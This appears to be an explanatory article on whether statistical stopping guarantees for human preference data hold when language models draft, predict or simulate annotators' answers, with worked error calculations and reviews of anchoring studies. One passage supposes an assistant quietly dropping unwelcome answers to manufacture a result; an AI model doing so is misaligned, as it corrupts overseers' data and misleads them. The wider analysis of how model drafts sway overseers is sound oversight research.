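# Whether stopping guarantees survive when language models draft, predict or simulate human preference answers

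## What does a stopping guarantee promise, and what does it assume about the answers?

A stopping rule determines, from the data collected so far, whether to collect more. In the oversight of AI systems, the data are often comparisons, in which a person sees two outputs or two policies and chooses the one they prefer. The people who answer are overseers, whose preferences are supposed to guide the system or to be used to judge it. Developers use these answers to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Others use them to rank finished models, as on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and compare two anonymous responses.

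Human answers are slow and expensive, and many comparisons have a clear winner long before a planned sample runs out. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) ranked models from three existing preference datasets with a rule that stopped early. They used roughly 7 to 22% of the available comparisons, and their rankings agreed with the data almost as well as rankings built from all of it. Stopping early is useful only if the result can be trusted, so a stopping rule usually comes with a guarantee, a statement of how often the rule will lead to a wrong result.

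Language models now take part in both asking and answering, so a stopping rule can correctly find the answer favoured by its data source without finding the one people would have given by themselves. Few had reason to distinguish the two when people supplied every answer unaided.

### What the rules promise

Statisticians call a procedure δ-correct if it announces a wrong result with probability at most δ, a number such as 0.05 that the user picks. For a choice among several options, *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that asking ends at some random time and the option then announced is the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples needed depends far more on how close the options are than on how small δ is. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard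 bound in which the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the gap between options but only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

A δ-correct guarantee applies to one stopping rule, which the data collector must fix beforehand and follow, but data collectors often don't. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to gather more data after checking whether the results were significant. The guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval no longer holds in that case, because the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at one sample size chosen in advance. If someone recomputes the interval after every answer and stops the first time it excludes "no preference", they will eventually stop even if no preference exists.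 Statisticians were already calling this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in the 1950s.

An anytime-valid method removes the problem because its guarantee holds whenever the data collector stops, for whatever reason. The usual form is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each answer, that all contain the true value with a stated probability. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives constructions that work at every sample size and don't need an exact model of how the data vary. The data collector can then choose when to stop based on the purpose of the study. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), on experiments that measure preferences over bundles of features, describes stopping once an effect is distinguishable from zero, once the interval is narrow enough, or once both are true. Waiting for both avoids stopping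 when an effect is barely significant and its size is still uncertain.

Bayesian rules offer a different guarantee. The analyst starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the overseers' preferences, updates it with each answer into a posterior, and stops when the posterior is sharp enough. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built such a rule at the UK AI Security Institute for testing language models. It ends sampling once the range holding 97% of the posterior probability is narrower than five percentage points, with a fallback for cases where more data have stopped narrowing the range. In nine validation settings it removed 57 to 97% of the planned trials. The rule guarantees the width of the range, but whether the range contains the true value depends on the statistical model behind it. In one of Pilditch's simulations, ranges with nominal 94%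 coverage contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

A rule of this kind may also stop without meeting its criterion. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) recommends asking questions until a bound computed from the posterior falls to 0.10 or a budget runs out. Between 28 and 70% of the runs stopped because the bound reached 0.10. The rest reached the budget limit first, so the posterior guarantee did not apply to them.

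Voting theory offers a stopping guarantee that involves no probability. In *Vote Elicitation*, Conitzer and Sandholm show that vote collection can end once the missing votes could not stop the leading candidate from winning, however they were cast. Later work calls such a candidate a necessary winner. With nineteen overseers and two options, collection can end when one option has ten votes. Conitzer and Sandholm favor stopping early partly because it saves people the effort of working out and communicating their preferences, and partly because it protects privacy by letting them reveal less. The rule needs no theory of error because it treats each ballot as final, but it does assume that each ballot is the voter's own.

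### A rule that stops at a lead of four

In a simple example of the statistical promise, the overseers prefer one of two options, A or B, and that option counts as the right one. Each answer names the right option with probability 0.7. Asking stops when one option is four answers ahead, and that option wins.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied a rule of the same form, which they call first-to-ahead-by-k, to repeated outputs of a language model working through the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The rule descends from the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s.

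Suppose A has received a answers and B has received b. The probability of this sequence is 0.7^a × 0.3^b if A is right and 0.3^a × 0.7^b if B is right. The ratio of the first to the second is (0.7/0.3)^(a−b), so the evidence depends only on the lead, a − b. Each answer for A adds ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847 to the logarithm of this ratio, and each answer for B subtracts the same amount.

The error follows from this ratio. Any sequence that ends with A ahead by k is (7/3)^k times as probable when A is right as when B is right. Adding up all such sequences gives

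P(announce A, if A is right) = (7/3)^k × P(announce A, if B is right).

The options are symmetric, so a single number e describes the chance of a wrong announcement in either case. Then 1 − e = (7/3)^k × e, which gives

e = 1 / (1 + (7/3)^k).

This is Meyerson and colleagues' formula with 0.7 put in. For e to be at most δ, the ratio has to reach (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.05 that is 19, and ln 19 = 2.94. Dividing 2.94 by 0.847 gives 3.48, so the rule needs a lead of four, because a lead is a whole number. A lead of three would leave an error of 7.3%. At four the ratio is 29.6 and the error is about 3.3%, which is below the promised 5% because the ratio exceeds 19 instead of equalling it.

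Each answer moves the lead towards the right option by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The final lead is four for the right option with probability 0.967 and four for the wrong option with probability 0.033, so it averages 3.74 towards the right option. Dividing by 0.4 gives a mean of about 9.3 answers. A quarter of the runs end after four answers, but about one in twenty needs more than twenty. A fixed-size panel deciding by majority would need nineteen people to reach the same 3.3% error rate, so stopping early roughly halves the average number of answers needed.

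We can compare all three kinds of promise on this example. Someone who started with even odds on A and B would give the leader a posterior probability of 96.7% at a lead of four, so "stop when the posterior passes 95%" is the same rule here as stopping at a lead of four. A voting rule for nineteen overseers would not stop after four straight answers for A, because the remaining fifteen votes could overturn the result. The lead-of-four rule is also anytime-valid, in the sense that if B is right, the chance that A is ever four ahead is (3/7)^4, or 3.4%, however long the asking continues.

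### Where the assumptions enter

Ramdas and colleagues explain guarantees of this kind through betting, and their picture puts every assumption into one line of arithmetic. Imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that B is right. The gambler starts with one unit of money, multiplies it by 7/3 whenever an answer favours A, and by 3/7 whenever an answer favours B. If B really is right, answers for A come with probability 0.3, and the average multiplier is

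0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 1.

Because the game is fair, a 1939 theorem by Jean Ville implies that the chance of the gambler's money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. A large sum therefore counts as evidence. This bound depends on the average multiplier being at most 1 at every step, which requires four assumptions.

The guarantee assumes **conditional independence**, meaning that, given the question and its right answer, one respondent's error doesn't change the probability of another's. This assumption is why the derivation could multiply 0.7s and 0.3s together. *Accuracy and Decision Time for Sequential Decision Aggregation* (2010) states the same condition for Wald's test, that the observations must be independent given which hypothesis is true. In the betting game, the chance of another wrong answer must still be 0.3 after three wrong answers in a row. If all the respondents have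 read the same misleading review, the chance will be higher, and the gambler's winnings will grow as if each repeat of the same mistake were independent evidence.

The **fixed noise** assumption is that every answer departs from the true preference with the same known or bounded probability. The number 0.847 comes from this assumption, which is common in the theory of sorting by comparison. *Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (2023) uses it to test an algorithm that learns from users. In that test, each comparison flips with the same probability, meant to cover hesitation and wrong button presses. If the probability of a wrong answer is 0.4 instead of 0.3, the average multiplier in the game rises to 1.19, so the gambler's money grows by about a fifth per answer on average with no real evidence behind it.

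| True accuracy of an answer | Wrong announcements | Mean number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 6.6 |
| 0.7 | 3.3% | 9.3 |
| 0.6 | 16.5% | 13.4 |
| 0.55 | 30.9% | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | no right answer to miss | 16 |

The calculation still holds when respondents differ in reliability, provided each new one is drawn at random from the same pool, because each answer is then right with the pool's average probability. It can fail when accuracy varies between questions. Suppose accuracy is 0.85 on half the questions and 0.55 on the other half. The average is still 0.7, but the rule now gives wrong results on about 15.5% of questions, nearly all of them in the 0.55 half.

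*Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (2015) models a person as comparing two things correctly if their values differ by more than some threshold, and unpredictably otherwise. This is roughly how one would expect human judgement to vary.

The bottom row of the table shows that when overseers have no preference, asking still stops after sixteen answers on average, and the announced result is equally likely to be either option. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this lack of preference is common on value-laden questions. They draw on survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart, and they distinguish people with no opinion from people who form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from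 existing preference data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that comparisons between clearly better and clearly worse outputs mostly measure something stable.

A stopping guarantee can hold without assuming fixed noise, but it then requires more answers. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues let the probability differ from prompt to prompt and test only whether the average is above or below one half. With an average of 0.7 on every prompt and an error of 5%, their formula gives an expected number of about 36 answers, compared with 9.3 for the rule that takes 0.7 as known.

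The guarantee assumes that the answers come from the people whose views count. The derivation compares "A is right" with "B is right", but it doesn't specify whose views determine which is right. Suppose that the answers come from a source whose majority favours B, while the overseers favour A. If each answer matches the source's majority with probability 0.7, the rule ends on B in 96.7% of runs. The guarantee then holds for the source's preference but not for the overseers', and a stricter threshold would only make the rule end on B more often.

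The mismatch can be subtle even when every respondent is an eligible human. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, so both report real preferences about different things.

The guarantee assumes that whoever picks the next comparison may use every earlier answer but not the one about to arrive. In the betting game, this means placing the stake before the card is turned. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues let the choice of prompt and the size of the bet depend only on past judgements. Ao and colleagues apply the same restriction to the decision whether to ask a human at all. Without it, an assistant could look at each answer, quietly drop the unwelcome ones, and produce a lead of four for either option.

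Voting rules do not need two of these conditions. Ballots can be correlated to any degree, and the guarantee involves no error rate. It depends entirely on the remaining condition, that the answers come from the right people.

### Asking the same person again

Since the rule counts answers, someone could try to save effort by asking one willing overseer the same question until the lead reaches four. Whether the repeated answers add new evidence depends on where the 0.3 comes from.

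If wrong answers come from momentary slips, repeating the question helps. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of an eye doctor who tries one lens after another, asks "better or worse?", and may repeat a question in case the patient misjudged. But a person can also repeat the same wrong answer. Jamieson and Nowak treat such persistent errors as a separate problem, which they address by using the structure of the whole ranking, where answers to different comparisons constrain each other. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) takes the extreme case, in which asking again always returns the same result. Under that model, the lead-of-four rule stops after exactly four answers, and the error is 30%, the same as for a single answer.

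The 0.3 may also reflect differences between people. If 70% of overseers firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, nobody is making a mistake. We then learn nothing about the other overseers by asking the same person again, even if that person answers honestly and consistently.

Real respondents fall somewhere between fresh draws and perfect repetition. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how models should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Leaving ties aside, two independent answers would agree 58% of the time if each had accuracy 0.7, and 68% of the time if each had accuracy 0.8. The observed figure therefore fits independent answers from fairly reliable people, but it fits equally well an accuracy of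 0.7 with about a quarter of the second answers carried over from the first. Asking again adds much less information in the second case, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the agreement rate alone. The sample is also small.

### Where a model can enter

A language model can come into this process in several ways, and each puts pressure on a different part of the calculation.

A language model can draft an answer that a person sees before giving their own. The pull of the draft on the person's answer is called anchoring. Drafting mainly threatens conditional independence, because if ten overseers see the same draft, it influences all ten. It also threatens the assumption of fixed noise, because a person's accuracy may now depend on whether the draft was right.

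Projects in which a model drafts the answers may also use informal stopping rules. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports a project in which a scholar corrected a model's grammatical analyses of medieval Latin and stopped after nine rounds, judging that further corrections taught the model little. The share of drafts that the scholar changed had levelled off after the fourth round, at about the same point as the independent accuracy measures, so it was a sound signal in this project. The paper recommends it as a low-effort stopping signal for projects with no independent standard. In those projects, though, a low share could also mean that the annotator had begun to accept drafts without checking them properly.

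A language model can predict answers by estimating what a person would say, even if that person may never be asked. Predictions are attractive because they are cheaper than human answers. Ao and colleagues use illustrative costs of $0.01 for a model's score and $0.20 for a human review. But relying on predictions puts at risk the assumption that answers come from the people whose views count. Ao and colleagues allow the model's bias to differ between options, for instance because the model favours long replies and one option produces them. Collecting more predictions does not average out this kind of bias.

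A language model can also simulate annotators. It is prompted to answer as a particular person or kind of person, so a hundred prompts produce what looks like a hundred respondents. Both the independence of these answers and their link to real people are in doubt, because one model with one training history produces them all. Independence is a concern even when a model answers only as itself. Meyerson and colleagues discard outputs with signs of confusion, such as a broken format, partly to reduce correlated errors among their votes.

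A language model can also choose the questions while people give all the answers. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used a model to predict which prompts would bring out a clear human preference, and selected those prompts more often. This doesn't affect the independence between respondents. The risks are that the model may use information it shouldn't when it chooses, and that the mix of questions may drift from the one that defines the right answer. Suppose two prompts are equally important, and people prefer A with probability 0.9 on the first and 0.2 on the second. A wins overall, with an average of 0.55. If the model selects the second prompt twice as often as the first, the raw average falls to 0.43 and B appears to win, even though every answer is an honest one from a person. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prevent this reversal by weighting each answer's contribution to the evidence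 according to how much the model over- or under-selected its prompt.

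## What happens when people answer after seeing a model's draft?

A stopping rule can fail long before people defer completely to a model's drafts. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that raters "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. The risk exists even though drafting looks like the mildest way to use a language model, since a person still gives every answer and can overrule every proposal.

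### One draft, many respondents

In a simple model of anchoring, all respondents see the same draft, and each adopts it with probability a and otherwise answers as they would have alone. Suppose, as before, that an overseer answering alone names the right option with probability 0.7. Let a be 0.4, and let the drafts be right on 80% of questions. The probability of a right answer is then

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82 if the draft is right, and

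0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 if the draft is wrong.

Averaged over all questions, accuracy is 0.74, compared with 0.7 without drafts. Checking single answers against the truth would correctly show that the drafts improved them. But a stopping rule combines several answers to the same question, and those answers are no longer conditionally independent. They share the draft as a source of error, even though the respondents never spoke to each other. The first answer to a question is wrong with probability 0.26. After three wrong answers in a row, the draft was probably wrong, and the chance that the fourth answer is also wrong rises to 0.54.

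The error formula for the lead-of-four rule can be applied to each kind of question separately. Under a right draft the odds of a right answer are 0.82/0.18 = 4.56, and the rule announces the wrong option with probability 1/(1 + 4.56^4), or 0.2%. Under a wrong draft the odds are 0.42/0.58 = 0.724, and the same formula gives 78.4%. The overall error is

0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.784 ≈ 0.16.

Drafting raised the error rate from about 3% to about 16%, more than three times the promised 5%. The mean number of answers fell from 9.3 to 7.8, because the rule stops after an average of 6.2 answers on questions with good drafts, though it takes 14.2 on those with bad drafts. Project managers see quicker decisions and more agreement, and could easily take both as signs that the drafts are helping.

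The usual way to lower an error rate is to require a larger lead, but that doesn't work here.

| Lead required | Error without drafts | Error when the draft is wrong | Overall error with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 58% | 26% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 65.6% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 72.5% | 15.3% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 78.4% | 15.9% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 87.4% | 17.5% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 93.0% | 18.6% |

When the model's draft is wrong, 58% of answers favour the wrong option, so collecting more answers makes the rule more likely to choose that option. As the required lead grows, the overall error rate approaches 20%, the share of drafts that are wrong, and no lead brings it below 15%.

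When the draft is wrong, an answer is still right with probability (1 − a) × 0.7. Extra answers help if this is above one half, which requires a to be below about 0.29, and hurt if it is lower. With a = 0.2, the probability is 0.56, and raising the lead from four to five reduces the overall error from 6.3% to just under 5%.

Most of the harm comes from respondents seeing the same draft. If each respondent saw a different draft, and each draft was independently right 80% of the time, every answer would be right with probability 0.74. The lead-of-four rule would then err on only 1.5% of questions, less than half its error rate without drafts. But one model's drafts for the same question are unlikely to have independent errors, so a project can't count on getting this benefit by generating a new draft for each person.

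Anchoring can also produce an apparent preference where the overseers have none. If they are indifferent between A and B, each answer matches the draft with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The rule then almost always selects the drafted option, and nobody could tell from the answers alone that the overseers were indifferent.

### How strongly people follow drafts

The size of the problem depends on a. The most detailed evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, crowdworkers read excerpts from community conversations in New York about vaccination during the Covid-19 pandemic and chose which of 20 themes applied. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts. A control group worked without suggestions. The other groups saw labels proposed by GPT-4 as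 a line of text below the excerpt, as the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI, or as options already highlighted in the answer form.

In the control group, a majority of three out of five people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. Among people who saw the proposals, that share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the form. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. All five people chose 8% of the proposed labels without seeing the suggestions, and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

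Schroeder and colleagues then used the majority labels as an answer key to grade GPT-4. They calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that appear in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided key and 0.79 against the assisted one, although its labels were the same in both cases. The assisted labels would also have changed a researcher's conclusions about the conversations. Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while those who had seen the suggestions as text found it in 19.

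GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per item without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. The assisted annotators felt more confident and failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the control group, so using such checks to catch careless work would not have revealed a problem.

These results allow a rough estimate of the adoption probability, a. Suppose that some proposed labels appeal to unaided annotators more than others, by enough to match the control group's figures of 40% for three or more people, 24% for four or more and 8% for all five. An a of 0.5 then predicts 82%, 56% and 24%, and an a of 0.6 predicts 89%, 67% and 31%. The observed ranges were 81–87%, 56–65% and 28–38%, so the value of 0.4 in the worked example is, if anything, low for this task.

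*The LLM Effect*, an earlier study by Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), gives little evidence that experts resist a model's suggestions better than crowdworkers do. Four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India, each labelling one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their chance-corrected agreement with the model averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them, and was higher with suggestions for every expert and every transcript. Four people are too few to establish the size of the effect. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts also worked faster with suggestions, at 225 words per minute instead of 96. In an earlier stage, the two experts who had received GPT-4's list of topics mostly merged or deleted its entries, and all four later agreed on a final list with five topics that the model had missed, including policing and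 surveillance.

Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also moved towards an AI's suggestion when estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. On average, they moved about halfway from their independent estimate to the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate, and they moved further under time pressure.

People can remain critical of drafts, however. Tilman Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 social science students to sort tweets by their attitude to government measures. Seven worked alone, seven saw suggestions from a fixed model, and seven saw suggestions from a model that was learning from their own answers by the second round. On 60 tweets with expert labels, the students working alone had an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for those who saw the fixed model's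 suggestions. The students with the fixed model accepted 73% of suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second. They also corrected 99 unrelated tweets that the model had mistaken for comments on government measures. The steady acceptance rate shows that anchoring wasn't growing, but not how strong it was, since nobody knows how many of the accepted labels the students would have chosen anyway.

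Most of this evidence comes from labelling tasks, and some of the models used are now old. The students' suggestions came from a small text classifier, and the other labelling studies used GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. A current model would probably draft more accurately and argue more persuasively, which would raise both *a* and the share of right drafts.

There is less evidence on comparisons, although annotators who compare AI outputs do use language models. The guideline for human annotators behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that collected pairwise preferences on a large scale, included instructions about using them. The experiment closest to a drafted comparison is in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice on a separate page. In 200 cases that page secretly showed the response they had rejected, labelled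 as the one they had selected. They missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. This suggests that someone who merely confirms a preference already entered in a form may not notice that it isn't theirs. The experiment doesn't measure a, because the false answer was presented as the person's own and the two responses no longer appeared side by side.

Preferences seem harder to change when money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Those who received advice stated a preference first, then discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person. Neither kind of advice changed how much people gave. Discussing what to do with one's own money is very different from quickly choosing between two chatbot replies, where the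 annotator may have little at stake and no settled view.

The value of a can also vary within one project. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) studied people who judged whether someone in an image was over or under 21, with a recommendation from an AI. They changed their minds reluctantly, gave weight to confidence, and treated advice that confirmed their first view differently from advice that contradicted it. If people rely most on a draft when they are least sure, anchoring will be strongest on close questions, where it takes the least anchoring to tip the majority. With an unaided accuracy of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the tipping point falls from 0.29 to 0.17.

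In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) show that how often people catch a mistake in a draft can depend heavily on the kind of mistake. They planted errors in emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, then asked 2,784 people to check the figures. People caught 82% of miscopied digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. With verdicts like these, a lead-of-four rule would reject a figure from the wrong year more than 99% of the time and accept a figure that broke the reporting rules about 96% of the time. Everyone in the experiment saw a draft, so the 31% rate may be low partly because the question itself is hard.

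In the same experiment, participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, while a bonus for accuracy made no difference. Like differences in reliability, these differences between people matter less if the rule draws respondents at random, but a project that recruits mostly AI enthusiasts will have a higher average a.

### When a good draft improves the result

People make mistakes too, and a good draft may correct them. In the anchoring model, seeing a draft makes a single answer more likely to be right whenever drafts are right more often than people. In the example, people are right 70% of the time, so drafts only have to be right more often than that, which is a low threshold.

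Drafts must be much more accurate to help a stopping rule than to help individual answers, because the rule already corrects independent human mistakes by collecting more answers. With a = 0.4, the lead-of-four rule does as well with drafts as without them only if the drafts are right on about 96% of questions. They must be right on about 94% to keep the error rate within the promised 5%. Drafts that are between 70% and 94% accurate improve individual answers but still break the guarantee.

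The German students' results fall on the favourable side of this line, but only for the 60 tweets used to test them. The fixed model's suggestions matched the expert label on 97% of these tweets, which came from the 200 that the researchers had used to build the model. On held-out tweets, the model was right only 68% of the time. The rise in the students' accuracy from 0.71 to 0.91 therefore shows the effect of nearly perfect drafts, and is much weaker evidence about the ordinary tweets they labelled. Agreement among the students also rose, but shared drafts raise agreement whether they are right or wrong.

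The reply also needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on what people say after reading the draft. Questions of fact have such a standard, but a comparison is meant to measure the overseers' own preference, so a draft can't be more accurate than they are in the way a reference book can. A draft can still help an overseer who has misread an output or overlooked a false statement, since that person would want to change their answer once they noticed. But if an overseer has no settled preference, the draft supplies an answer rather than correcting a mistake.

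Much therefore depends on whether people use the draft to check something or just copy its answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found signs of both. They gave people logic questions from a law school admission test along with an AI answer that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw the AI's reasoning scored 72.5%, better than the AI. Written reasoning of this kind can be checked line by line. On visual puzzles, people who saw an explanation corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any form of help, although the differences were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, people with explanations still corrected just 47.5% of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, most of them were too, so asking more people would not have corrected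 those answers.

### Changing what people see

The most direct remedy is to collect each person's answer before showing the draft. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt* at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators inferred facts about a speaker from short sentences. The annotators first labelled on their own, and the team used the model's labels mainly to choose cases for a senior expert to recheck. A stopping rule that counts only such first answers avoids anchoring but gives up any help from the draft. The recheck can bring the bias back. If an expert reviews only the yes-or-no labels on which the person and the model disagree, every change moves the data towards the model. The Duolingo team limited this risk by running random audits and keeping the annotator's label unless clear evidence contradicted it.

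A project may instead let people revise their first answer and count the revised one. This probably weakens anchoring without removing it. In another of Cohen and colleagues' studies, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%. If the AI was right 76% of the time, as the participants were told, the adoption probability was about a third. In a separate study, people who saw the AI's answer from the start scored at least 53.5%, compared with 24.6% for those without help. The AI was right on 60% of those puzzles, which implies an adoption probability of at least 0.8. The puzzles and participants differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. Each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, cut people's odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. However, *Who Does What?*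 (2026) cites work in which measures that force people to think for themselves made over-reliance on automation worse.

Another option is to show two drafts that argue for opposite answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind as one of nine forms of assistance for people checking the accuracy of AI-written sentences. They focused on 280 sentences the AI was unsure about, where it was right less often than the unaided raters. Showing raters an argument for "accurate" beside one for "inaccurate" caused no measurable over-reliance, but it didn't help either, and the raters may have ignored both arguments.

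Opposed drafts don't necessarily cancel out. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to everyday questions on a five-point scale, with GPT-4o's arguments for an answer, against it, or both. On questions about social situations, people rated the standard answer about 1.8 points higher than a wrong alternative when they saw no arguments. With arguments for and against each answer, the gap shrank to about 1.0. If the same happens with comparisons, two opposed drafts will make a clear preference look like a close one. The stopping rule will then need more answers and make more mistakes, though it won't systematically favour one side.

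In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people make predictions, then gave them advice from one, three or five AI advisers. People relied too much on advisers who agreed with one another. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but widespread disagreement confused people. Three drafts from similar models could therefore anchor people more strongly than one if all three make the same mistake.

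Showing people the model's confidence may not be enough to tell them when to be careful. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence did worse than unaided raters on sentences where the AI was wrong, even though the confidence figures were fairly accurate. Cohen and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy from showing probabilities beside the AI's answer, on either the visual puzzles or the logic questions.

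The most promising remedy is to have the model gather evidence and the person make the judgement. Of the forms of assistance that Jain and colleagues tried, only search results with selected quotations helped raters when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Raters given this material were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) used a similar approach, in which a system marked likely errors in a translation and a person checked the marks before giving the score. The time spent per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, and the researchers found little automation bias. When people compare two AI outputs, a model could likewise point out factual errors in both and leave the choice blank, although its selection of errors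 could still favour one output.

Even this benefit may not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after they had gained practice, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and raters were now less accurate with the display of verdicts and confidence than with no help. A value of a measured at the start of a project may therefore be wrong by the end, unless the project keeps updating it by withholding drafts from some respondents at random.

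## How much evidence do many simulated annotators provide?

A project can avoid anchoring by asking simulated annotators instead of people, and can collect a hundred answers before one overseer finishes reading the question. A stopping rule that counts these answers will reach its required lead almost at once. How much evidence the answers provide depends on how often the simulated annotators make the same mistakes on the same questions.

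### Counting correlated votes

Suppose that k annotators answer each question, and score an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every score has the same variance, σ², and every pair of annotators has the same correlation between scores, φ, measured across many questions. The variance of the average score is then

(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)φ].

The term kσ² comes from the annotators' individual variances, and the term with φ comes from the k(k − 1) ways of pairing one annotator with another. An average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent votes that would pin down the average equally well:

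n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people interviewed in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. With 25 annotators and φ = 0.39, it gives 25/10.36, or about 2.4 votes. Adding more annotators raises n towards 1/φ, about 2.6 here, but never above it.

| Annotators | φ = 0.1 | φ = 0.39 | φ = 0.57 | φ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
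| 25 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| No limit | 10 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.05 |

*RoPoLL* (2026) derives the same ceiling for the average score from a panel of model judges. It treats correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between different language models as typical, so a panel gains almost nothing after its second or third member.

### When the annotators share a leaning

The lead-of-four rule shows how correlation affects a stopping guarantee. Suppose the simulated annotators are right 70% of the time on average, like the overseers in the original example, but share a bias. On three quarters of the questions, the bias favors the correct answer, and each annotator is right with probability 0.9. On the remaining quarter, it favors the wrong one, and each annotator is right with probability 0.1. The average accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so a check of single answers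 would find exactly the accuracy assumed in the rule.

When the leaning is right, the odds of a right answer are 9 to 1, and the rule errs with probability 1/(1 + 9^4), or 0.015%. When the leaning is wrong, the odds are reversed and the rule errs 99.985% of the time. The overall error is

0.75 × 0.00015 + 0.25 × 0.99985 ≈ 0.25,

five times the promised 5%. The rule also stops sooner. Each answer moves the lead by 0.8 on average in the direction of the leaning, so the rule needs about five answers, compared with 9.3 when the errors are independent. On two thirds of the questions, the first four answers all agree. Raising the required lead to eight doubles the average number of answers to ten and leaves the error at 25%.

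In this example, the answers to any single question are independent draws, with an accuracy of either 0.9 or 0.1. The correlation appears across questions because the project team doesn't know which kind of question it is facing. Accuracy varies between questions with a variance of 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12, and a single answer has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so φ is 0.12/0.21, or about 0.57. Any number of these annotators is therefore worth fewer than two independent votes.

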